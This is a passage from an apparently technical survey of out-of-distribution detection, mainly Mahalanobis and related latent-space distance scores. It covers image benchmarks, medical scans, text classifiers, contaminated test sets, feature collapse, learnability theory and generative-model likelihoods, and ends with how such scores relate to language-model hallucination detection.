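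Lee and colleagues got the 96.4% by fitting layer weights and other settings partly on images of house numbers, and they tuned ODIN the same way. When they used adversarial examples instead, the distance's score fell to 75.8% and ODIN's to 40.3%. The drop was larger for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the distance's score fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, though this was still about twice softmax confidence's 20.3%.

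The early results did not carry over well to larger images and more classes. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019), Roady, Hayes and colleagues trained a ResNet on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They measured the distance only at the last hidden layer, to avoid fitting layer weights on OOD data, and tuned every method on random noise. With photographs of scenes as the OOD data, the distance had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.82 for softmax confidence and 0.91 for ODIN. It also had the lowest AUROC of the six methods on ImageNet's other 500 classes, at 0.69.

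The ranking changed when Roady and colleagues trained the network on 217 kinds of scene and tested it on kinds it had not seen. The distance scored 0.71, the best of the six methods, while softmax confidence scored 0.59 and ODIN 0.47. This classifier was right only 55% of the time, compared with 78% for the ImageNet classifier, and they found that scores based on the output tend to be only as good as the classifier. Distance may therefore be more useful when the classifier is weak.

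### Forty-four ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein ran the broadest recent test of the distance, using 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD collections from the OpenOOD benchmark. NINCO and SSB-hard are near-OOD, while iNaturalist (photographs of species), Textures, and OpenImages-O (general photographs) are far-OOD. Müller and Hein publish the share of OOD images that a detector misses when 95% of normal images pass. The table instead gives the share caught (the TNR at 95% TPR), averaged over the 44 networks and rounded. The far-OOD column is calculated from their near-OOD and overall averages.

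| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | NINCO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 34% | 56% | 41% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31% | 65% | 39% |
| ViM | 37% | 72% | 45% |
| Mahalanobis | 38% | 71% | 46% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41% | 70% | 51% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 47% | 77% | 57% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 47% | 71% | 57% |

Distance has a clear advantage on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, the plain Mahalanobis distance beats softmax confidence by only about 3 points, and the nearest-neighbour distance does worse than softmax. Mahalanobis++, which first scales every vector to unit length, is the best method for 30 of the 44 networks and has no settings to tune on the test data. It still misses more than half of the near-OOD images on average.

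Much as the relative distance's formula suggests, subtracting the background distance from the plain score improves detection of near-OOD images and slightly worsens detection of far-OOD ones. With unit-length vectors, the subtraction makes almost no difference to near-OOD detection and lowers far-OOD performance by about 6 points.

Detection rates vary widely between the collections in these averages. For the SwinV2-B classifier, Mahalanobis++ detected 98% of the iNaturalist images but only 38% of those in SSB-hard. The energy score, which uses only the logits, detected 52% of SSB-hard, so a detector that doesn't use the latent space can be the better choice for some near-OOD data.

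Distance can also miss images that look easy to detect. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with synthetic images, such as noise and solid colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector missed more than 10% of the images. The plain distance failed 5 tests with one network, 10 with another and 14 with a third. Mahalanobis++ passed all 17 tests with all three networks.

### The choice of network

The same score can work well on one classifier and poorly on another. On NINCO, the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 69% of the images for one vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), compared with 43% for softmax confidence. For SwinV2-B, the distance detected 42% and softmax confidence 52%. SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well the distance will work. Scaling the vectors raised the distance's detection rate to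 69% for SwinV2-B and lowered it to 64% for the vision transformer.

Architecture doesn't explain the difference either. Müller and Hein tested a second vision transformer with the same design and the same pretrained starting weights. It differed only in the learning rate and the way training images were varied during the last stage of training. It was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, but the plain distance detected only 30% of NINCO, compared with 69% for the first network.

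The worst case was a ResNet-50 trained to pull images of the same class together and push other classes apart. The plain distance caught 4.5% of the OOD images across the five collections, slightly less than the 5% that random flagging would catch at that threshold. Scaling the vectors to unit length raised the share to 55.5%, so the vectors contained useful information that the plain distance did not use.

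Pretraining on more data generally helps. With Mahalanobis++, the large ConvNeXtV2 network detected 64% of OOD images when trained on ImageNet alone, and 81% when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Detection with softmax confidence also improved, from 41% to 65%, so the benefit isn't specific to distance. Part of the gain may arise because the SSB-hard test set takes its OOD classes from ImageNet-21k, and the pretrained network may have already learned to recognize them.

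Results on CIFAR-100 vary just as much. Müller and Hein tested six OOD collections, including CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis++ detected 27% of the OOD images with an ordinary ResNet-18 and 81% with a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Much of the progress since 2018 therefore seems to come from better networks, with better scoring methods adding to it. Across the 44 ImageNet classifiers, the highest overall detection rate was 82%, for a large transformer called EVA02. With that network, Mahalanobis++ missed 29% of near-OOD images and 10% of far-OOD images.

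### Newer benchmark results

Most other recent comparisons use far fewer networks. Both *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cover three architectures on ImageNet (ResNet-50, Swin-T and ViT-B/16), which may be too few to rank detectors. Knowing the architecture also does little to predict how well the plain distance will work. The two vision transformers above are both ViT-B/16, yet the distance caught 69% of the images with one and 30% of the same images with the other. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* also takes its comparison figures from earlier papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard, so it is harder to tell whether an improvement came from the new score or from a different network.

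Authors disagree on which collections are near-OOD, and the choice can change the conclusion. OpenOOD counts iNaturalist and OpenImages-O as far-OOD for ImageNet, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, lists both as near-OOD. With Mahalanobis++ on SwinV2-B, the near-OOD average is 53% under OpenOOD's division and 74% under the survey's. The survey's division leaves Textures, at 71%, as the only far-OOD collection of the five, so near-OOD images appear slightly easier to detect than far-OOD ones.

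The gap between near and far, as OpenOOD divides them, persists in methods that work quite differently. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a large pretrained model that represents images and text in a shared latent space. Its detector compares an image with the names of the normal classes and with "negative" texts that stand for everything else. With ImageNet as the normal data, the AUROC was 0.97 for Textures (far) and 0.84 for NINCO (near). With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it was almost exactly 1 for handwritten digits (far) and 0.84 for CIFAR-10 (near).

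Other new methods have made more progress on far-OOD data. *OODD* (2025) keeps a dictionary of representations that it updates during testing, and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.82 for the next best method, nearest-neighbour distance. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, *OODD* reports the best AUROC but not the best false positive rate, which it attributes to the considerable overlap between near-OOD and normal images.

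*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found a similar split on ImageNet. Its method, which uses 50,000 ImageNet images, outperformed every other method on far-OOD data, but methods whose networks had trained on all 1.2 million images usually did better on near-OOD data. The paper attributes this to the amount of training data. That is plausible because more normal images should show more precisely where a class ends, but the methods also differ in other ways.

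### Chest X-rays

Distance did much worse on the medical scans that Anthony and Kamnitsas studied. They trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The table gives the AUROC for an 18-layer ResNet in two tests. The training data excluded scans with pacemakers in one test and women's scans in the other.

| Score | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
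| Maximum softmax probability | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Distances at all layers, added | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Distance at the best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

At the last hidden layer, the distance was slightly worse than softmax confidence. Leaving that layer out of the sum improved both results by 6 or 7 points, so combining all the layers does not remove the effect of a bad one. But finding the best single layer requires testing on labelled OOD scans, and even at that layer the detector wrongly ranks about a quarter of the pairs of in-distribution and OOD scans.

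The best layer for each anomaly also changed with the network, so it could not be chosen from the kind of anomaly alone. In the ResNet, pacemakers were easiest to detect after the 51st operation and women's scans after the 44th. In VGG16, another common image network, the order was reversed, with pacemakers easiest to detect after the 40th operation and women's scans after the 43rd.

Anthony and Kamnitsas measured their system of four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of OOD scans caught and the share of normal scans passed. With thresholds tuned on the test tasks, which favours the method, the system reached 71.4% over the two tasks together, a modest gain over the 68.1% reached by a single weighted sum of layers.

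These tests also differ from most image benchmarks. Pleural effusion is the same disease in women and men, so the second test involves a covariate shift, which a good classifier should ignore. A hospital may still want a warning, because the classifier's accuracy on women is unknown.

Detector settings may also not transfer from natural images to medical ones. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling* notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on natural images, and it searches for new settings on each benchmark, including the medical benchmark OpenMIBOOD.

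### Text

Text classifiers show the same contrast between distant and closely related inputs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into vectors but does not generate answers. After training on film reviews labelled as positive or negative, RoBERTa produced one vector per text, and the detector measured that vector's Mahalanobis distance from the training reviews. The AUROC was 0.93 for newsgroup posts, 0.94 for news articles and 0.90 for sentence pairs from a test of logical inference. Nearest-neighbour distance gave AUROCs within 0.02 of these.

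When the OOD inputs were more similar to the normal data, however, distance barely separated the two. Balachandran trained RoBERTa to sort newsgroup posts by topic, left out the group on Macintosh hardware, and used that group as the OOD data. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.51, and the nearest-neighbour distance 0.57. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal and Macintosh posts reached 0.91 on the same kind of vector. The Macintosh vectors therefore differed from the normal ones, but not in a way that placed them farther from the normal data.

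A detector can score highly in the first test without recognizing an unfamiliar topic, because film reviews and news articles differ in subject, style and length. A language model that receives an unusual question from its own field is closer to the Macintosh case. RoBERTa is also much smaller than current language models and produces a label instead of an answer, so its scores can't be applied directly to models that generate text.

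### Faulty test sets

Some detection results are misleading because the test data are faulty, most commonly because a supposedly OOD collection contains normal classes. According to Balachandran's account of *In or Out?*, more than half of the images in some widely used collections show objects from the normal classes. Müller, Hein and their coauthors on *In or Out?* built the NINCO collection by checking its images by hand. Müller and Hein report that most OOD collections in OpenOOD have some contamination.

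Contamination limits the score that even a perfect detector can get. Suppose a share $c$ of the "OOD" images actually shows normal classes, and that these images look just like the other normal images. A detector that separates all genuine OOD images from normal ones will then have

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c) + \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{TNR at 95\% TPR} = (1-c) + 0.05\,c$$

If 20% of the test images labelled OOD actually show in-distribution objects, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.90 and appears to catch 81% of the OOD images. If 50% do, the figures are 0.75 and 52.5%. A worse detector can score higher by flagging in-distribution objects for an unusual background or style, because the test counts those mistakes as successes.

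NINCO changes the order of some methods. In Müller and Hein's study, the plain Mahalanobis distance caught an average of 57.5% of the images across all five OpenOOD collections, slightly more than the 56.4% caught by GEN, a score based on softmax probabilities. On NINCO alone, GEN caught 48.0% and the plain distance caught 46.2%. The advantage of Mahalanobis++ over the plain distance was also larger on NINCO, at 10.9 points compared with 7.6 across all five collections. Cleaning may not fully explain this increase, because NINCO is also a near-OOD collection, and the advantage was already 9.6 points across both near-OOD collections.

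Balachandran found a different fault, in which the normal data included the class that the detector was supposed to flag. The test used scanned business documents and a network that classifies them by type. Memos served as the OOD class, even though the network had trained on them and the reference set included them. The detector switched off random sets of attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the input), recorded how the representation changed, and computed a Mahalanobis distance from those changes. Its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance.

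The detector was measuring familiarity correctly. Memos lay well inside the reference set, closer to its centre than many of the normal test documents, so they got lower deviation scores. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and the reference set and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911, a much-quoted jump. Two simpler detectors also improved and ended up slightly ahead of it. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the network's representations went from 0.555 to 0.937, and the nearest-neighbour distance from 0.634 to 0.924.

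Retraining changed both the network and the reference set. To separate their effects, Balachandran took image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and removed the supposed OOD class from the reference set without changing the networks. Across 20 such cases, the better of the two distances had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included and between 0.81 and 1.00 with it removed. Including the class in the reference set is therefore enough to cause the failure.

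This fault does not seem to be widespread. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairings of normal and OOD image collections for a warning sign: a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separates the two groups almost perfectly, while the distances do badly. Only one pairing showed this pattern, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, where the better distance had an AUROC of 0.635. The cause was overlap rather than a leak, since CIFAR-100's narrow classes cover much of the same subject matter as CIFAR-10's broad ones, and many of the OOD images therefore land among the normal data. The audit covered only four networks and no ImageNet benchmark, but it gives no reason to attribute the weak near-OOD results on standard image tests to leaks.

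## When do unfamiliar inputs look normal?

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on three of CIFAR-10's ten classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). It classified test images of these classes with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from these normal images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. On a plot of the representations, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have those too, so the network could learn its task without learning any features that set dogs apart. Dogs belong to none of the three classes, so faulty test data can't explain the result.

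Li and colleagues argue that distance scores measure the wrong thing. A distance measures whether an input's features are atypical of the training data, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. The dogs do come from a different distribution, but their features are typical of cats. If the features lack the information needed to tell them apart, no scoring formula can recover it. This is a strong objection to a method that catches most far-OOD images on ImageNet, and how much it matters depends on how much of the error comes from missing information.

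### Splitting the error

Li and colleagues measured this for two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each OOD collection, they trained a linear classifier on labelled representations of normal and OOD images, then tested it on held-out representations. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no labelled OOD examples to learn from. They also computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the leading principal components, the directions in which the normal and OOD representations vary most. They tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 components and kept the number that gave the highest AUROC.

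With $A$ for AUROC, the gap between the plain distance and a perfect score has three parts:

$$1-A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}}$$

In Balachandran's newsgroup test, the distance had an AUROC of 0.51 and the linear classifier had 0.91. Indistinguishable features therefore account for only 0.09 of the distance's 0.49 shortfall from a perfect score. The other 0.40 arises because the distance gives too little weight to the directions that separate unfamiliar inputs from normal ones.

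On ImageNet, keeping only the most useful components raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the oracle. The features therefore contained much of the information, but irrelevant directions obscured it.

However, choosing the components requires OOD images. For one transformer, the 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD collection, worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM use only normal data, but on the transformers they gave little or no improvement over the plain distance.

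Li and colleagues call the oracle's own error irreducible, which is slightly too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary. If OOD vectors formed a ring around a cluster of normal ones, it would do little better than chance, even though a distance score would separate the two groups perfectly. The oracle's error is therefore an estimate of the limit, and a more flexible classifier might make fewer errors.

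Larger networks reduce this error slowly. Li and colleagues tested ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, and the oracle still fell more than 5 AUROC points short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six practical scores did worse than the oracle on all twelve networks in that comparison.

Logit-based scores have the same problem, because the network computes its logits from the same features. They also do a poor job of separating unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. A photograph of a desk may show several objects from ImageNet's classes, so a classifier can be unsure which label to choose even though the image is normal. When Li and colleagues compared such multi-label images with ImageNet-OOD, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

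### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

Researchers call the dogs' failure feature collapse. Training a classifier rewards it for separating its own classes, and it can discard other differences between inputs along the way. OOD inputs may then land among normal ones. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe how several methods try to prevent this by tying distances in latent space to distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the requirement as

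$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \le d_F(f(x_1),f(x_2)) \le K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

where $d_I$ is the distance between two inputs, $d_F$ is the distance between their representations, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same point. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump in latent space.

SNGP, a method from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), encourages this property through spectral normalisation. This technique rescales a layer's weights to limit how far the layer can stretch a vector. It works together with the residual blocks of a ResNet, each of which adds a correction $g(h)$ to its input $h$. Suppose $g$ multiplies distances by at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha < 1$. The correction can then cancel only part of the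 distance between two vectors, so

$$(1-\alpha)\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert \le \lVert (h_1+g(h_1))-(h_2+g(h_2))\rVert \le (1+\alpha)\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert$$

These bounds multiply from block to block. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and ten blocks, the guarantee allows distances to shrink by a factor of ten billion or grow by a factor of about 600. The guarantee is therefore weak for a deep network, although trained networks probably stay far from these extremes.

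Batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers, can weaken it further. SNGP leaves batch normalisation layers unconstrained. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that these layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained ResNets, and extended the constraint to them.

SNGP also replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues propose a simpler method, DDU, which keeps the ordinary softmax layer, trains the network with spectral normalisation, and then fits a Gaussian to the representations of each class. DDU treats an input as unfamiliar if its representation has low density under these Gaussians. It resembles the method of Lee and colleagues, but doesn't perturb inputs, combine layers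 or need OOD data for tuning.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared AUROCs over 25 runs. The first three result columns are for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the last for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet (CIFAR-100 network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.815 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.789 |
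| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.830 |

Softmax entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. DDU beat softmax entropy in every column and roughly matched an ensemble that takes five times as much compute to run. Its largest gain was on house numbers, which are far-OOD, while its gains on the other collections were 2 or 3 points. SNGP did worse than softmax entropy on house numbers and on the CIFAR-100 network.

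The table doesn't show how much of DDU's gain comes from distance-preserving training, because the rows differ in their scores as well as their training. In another test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as OOD data. The densities of the digits and the clothing overlapped for two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, but separated for a ResNet with spectral normalisation. The ResNet also has a different architecture, so the separation may not be due to spectral normalisation alone.

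Postels and colleagues varied how strongly networks were constrained to preserve distances between inputs. Stronger constraints did not reliably improve either OOD detection or the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They suspect the problem is the choice of distance, since Euclidean distance between images reflects little of their content. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would keep every dog image distinct from every cat image, but the dog images could still lie inside the cat cluster.

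An extended paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), reports improvements on both images and text despite this mismatch, and calls them perhaps surprising. Distance-preserving training may therefore help in practice for reasons that the theory doesn't capture. Another method, MIR, aims to preserve information instead of distances by training a second network to reconstruct the input from the representation. Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint in four methods, and MIR was the only one that clearly got better at recognizing wrong predictions as the constraint got stronger.

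### Training on OOD examples

If normal data don't show which features matter, a developer might add some OOD data to the training set. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus a third category for everything else. Its training examples for the third category were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then recognized bottles and cans as OOD but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

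Outlier exposure is a related method that trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the normal classes when it receives an outlier. On a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection for most datasets of new classes, but not for handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed the normal classes with a changed appearance, which the network should still classify correctly.

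Ensembles don't need OOD examples, but they measure uncertainty about which normal class to choose. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as normal data are added, even though OOD inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In a small experiment with a related Bayesian method, detection got worse as the training set grew.

### What can be learned from normal data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when detection is possible in principle. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only normal examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its type of detector could achieve. It must do so for every pair of normal and OOD distributions in a permitted set, and the number of examples it needs can't depend on the pair.

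"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for every possible pair of normal and OOD distributions. Overlap between the two distributions is enough to make detection hard to learn, because where both kinds of input occur, the best decision depends on how common OOD inputs are there, and normal examples contain no information about that.

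Even when normal and OOD inputs don't overlap, a detector may still be unable to tell them apart. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be OOD or a normal one that hasn't come up yet. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee is of little practical use.

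Their positive results hold only under further restrictions, such as a limited number of possible distributions for the normal data. They conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the normal data in both subject and style, and that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis from error rates to AUROC and again found impossible cases with and without overlap.

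Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples depend on the distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between normal and OOD inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if normal and OOD inputs are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart, or if they don't overlap and either the normal or the OOD data have a suitably smooth density.

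When the gap is known, the algorithm accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer normal inputs as the number of training examples grows. This algorithm is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$, so the theorem gives a condition under which distance scores are sound.

A latent-space detector needs a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in latent space. In Li and colleagues' three-class network, the representations of dogs and cats overlapped, so the theorem offers no guarantee for telling them apart. The theorems also concern inputs drawn at random, but a person can craft an input to score as normal.

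### Why modelling the inputs directly is no simple cure

A generative model seems to avoid feature collapse, because it learns the distribution $p(x)$ of the inputs and has no classes to separate. An unfamiliar image should therefore get a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a model that can compute an image's exact likelihood. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

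| Images given to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

The model assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to its own training images. The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images is about 1.07 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. A typical house number therefore gets a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high as a typical test image. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of collections. A model trained on house numbers did not show the reversal when tested on CIFAR-10.

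When there are many dimensions, a point can have a high density and still be unlike typical samples. A Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the centre, but a random sample lies at a squared distance of about 3,072 from the centre and practically never falls near it. An image with little variation may be like the central point, with a high density but no resemblance to the training data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that new images most often get a higher density than the training images when the new images are simpler. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) found that this also depends on the prior, the distribution that the model assumes for its latent variables.

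A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), tested whether likelihoods were close to the usual values for normal data, so that an unusually high likelihood could also count as a warning. The test succeeded in several of the hard cases. Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on the quantity measured. For example, the centre of the Gaussian has a length of 0, which is highly atypical, but its coordinates also average 0, which is perfectly typical.

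Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues scored images with a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. This type of model generates images by removing noise step by step. The method detected unfamiliar images reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

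A perfect model of normal data would still leave out half of the comparison. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

A generative model of normal data estimates only $p_{\text{in}}$. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal data follow a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the true normal density flags points far from 0 on either side, although nearly all the far points on the left are normal. Its AUROC is 0.86. Flagging the largest values of $x$ gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the OOD data lie.

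The same conflict appears in latent space. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. The model described normal data less and less well, yet detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The fitted covariance evidently emphasized the wrong directions for that network and dataset. This isn't a general rule, because Kamoi and Kobayashi found low-variance directions useful for detecting house numbers.

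What counts as OOD also depends on what the user wants to detect. Suppose half the training pictures show cats of 10 breeds and half show dogs of 1,000 breeds, with each breed equally common within its species. A model that learns these frequencies gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. It would rank the dogs as more suspicious than the cats, which doesn't help a user who wants to detect horses.

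### Catching errors instead

A defender of distance scores can accept most of this and reply that a detector only needs to warn when the network is likely to be wrong, not every time the distribution changes. Flagging a foggy picture that the network classifies correctly would waste someone's time, since letting it pass does no harm.

Postels and colleagues tested this directly by corrupting CIFAR images with noise, blur and other effects, then measuring how well each score separated wrong predictions from right ones. They also had a network label every pixel in scenes from a driving simulator as the light faded or rain set in. The table gives the AUROC.

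| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

DDU and MIR both score an input by the density of its representation. DDU did worse than softmax entropy on all three tests, and slightly worse than chance on the driving scenes. MIR did about as well as softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 and worse on the other two tests. SNGP, which estimates uncertainty from its predictions, did better than softmax entropy on the CIFAR images and equally well on the driving scenes.

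This is probably because a representation contains more information than the network needs for its decision. Fading light may move every pixel's vector away from the training data without changing most of the labels the network assigns. DDU can therefore detect the change in light well but still be poor at finding the mislabeled pixels. Errors also occur close to the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues made ambiguous handwritten digits, and the density of these digits' representations overlapped with that of clear digits. A wrong answer to such an input has an ordinary deviation score. So would a false answer from a language model if its hidden states looked normal.

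The defenders' reply is stronger for new classes. A classifier that can only output "cat" or "truck" is certain to be wrong about a picture of a house number, so detecting the unfamiliar input also detects the error. This makes DDU's AUROC of 0.979 for house numbers useful. But any label for the dogs was also certain to be wrong, and the distance missed them because the network represented them much like cats.

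Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU to use softmax entropy for finding ambiguous inputs and density for finding unfamiliar ones, but Postels and colleagues tested only its density. In the digit experiment, entropy identified the ambiguous digits but took arbitrary values for the clothing. Density separated the clothing from the digits but did not identify the ambiguous ones. A system that has to catch both kinds of error therefore needs both scores, but neither would have caught a dog that the three-class network confidently labelled a cat.

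## Why would a hallucination be out of distribution?

Latent-space deviation can only reveal hallucinations if something unusual happens inside the model when it gives a false answer. There are three different claims about what that might be, and they are easy to run together:

- Unfamiliar prompts: the model hallucinates when the prompt is unlike its training data.
- Unusual hidden states: the hidden states of false answers are unlike those of correct answers.
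- Weak commitment: when the model produces a false answer, it spreads probability over several possible tokens instead of giving most of it to one.

Each claim needs a different measurement. A detector of unfamiliar prompts compares the prompt's hidden states with those of normal prompts, while a detector of unusual hidden states needs a reference set of correct answers. Weak commitment can be measured from the token probabilities, without a reference set.

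The table gives an example for each combination of prompt and answer. The sentence about Barack Obama comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025). The German sentence comes from *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* by Wang and Sennrich (2020), who gave it to two versions of a translation system trained only on medical texts.

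| | Correct answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt | "Barack Obama was born in the city of" → Honolulu | The same prompt → Chicago |
| Unfamiliar prompt | "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") → "We have found it" | The same prompt → "Do not pass it" |

The German word "ihn" can mean "him" or "it", so "We have found it" is acceptable. The two answers in each row have the same prompt, so measuring the prompt alone cannot distinguish the correct answer from the false one.

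A model can also be strongly committed to its output on an unfamiliar prompt. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022), a summarizer trained on BBC articles gave its output higher probability on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles, even though a common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Conversely, a model may be weakly committed to its answer when asked to name a French city, because this familiar request has dozens of correct answers.

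The distance between a hidden state and those of correct answers doesn't necessarily indicate how strongly the model favors one token. The model may give one token nearly all the probability when the hidden state is far away, or divide the probability between two synonyms when the hidden state is ordinary.

### Forced choices and changes of domain

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, argue that hallucinations are linked to out-of-distribution inputs by comparing a language model with an image classifier. A cat-dog classifier has to label an airplane as a cat or a dog, and they describe this forced label as the classifier's version of a hallucination. Similarly, a language model's last layer always gives some token the highest logit, whether or not the model has learned the relevant fact.

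The analogy is imperfect because no label is right for the airplane, whereas the language model's vocabulary contains the tokens for both "Honolulu" and "I don't know". A false answer about Obama is therefore more like an ordinary misclassification than an unknown class, and the density scores that Postels and colleagues tested were poor at detecting misclassifications. The two scores that Liu and colleagues adapt, NCI and fDBD, compare the hidden state with the output layer's weights and decision boundaries, so the paper's results are mainly evidence about weak commitment.

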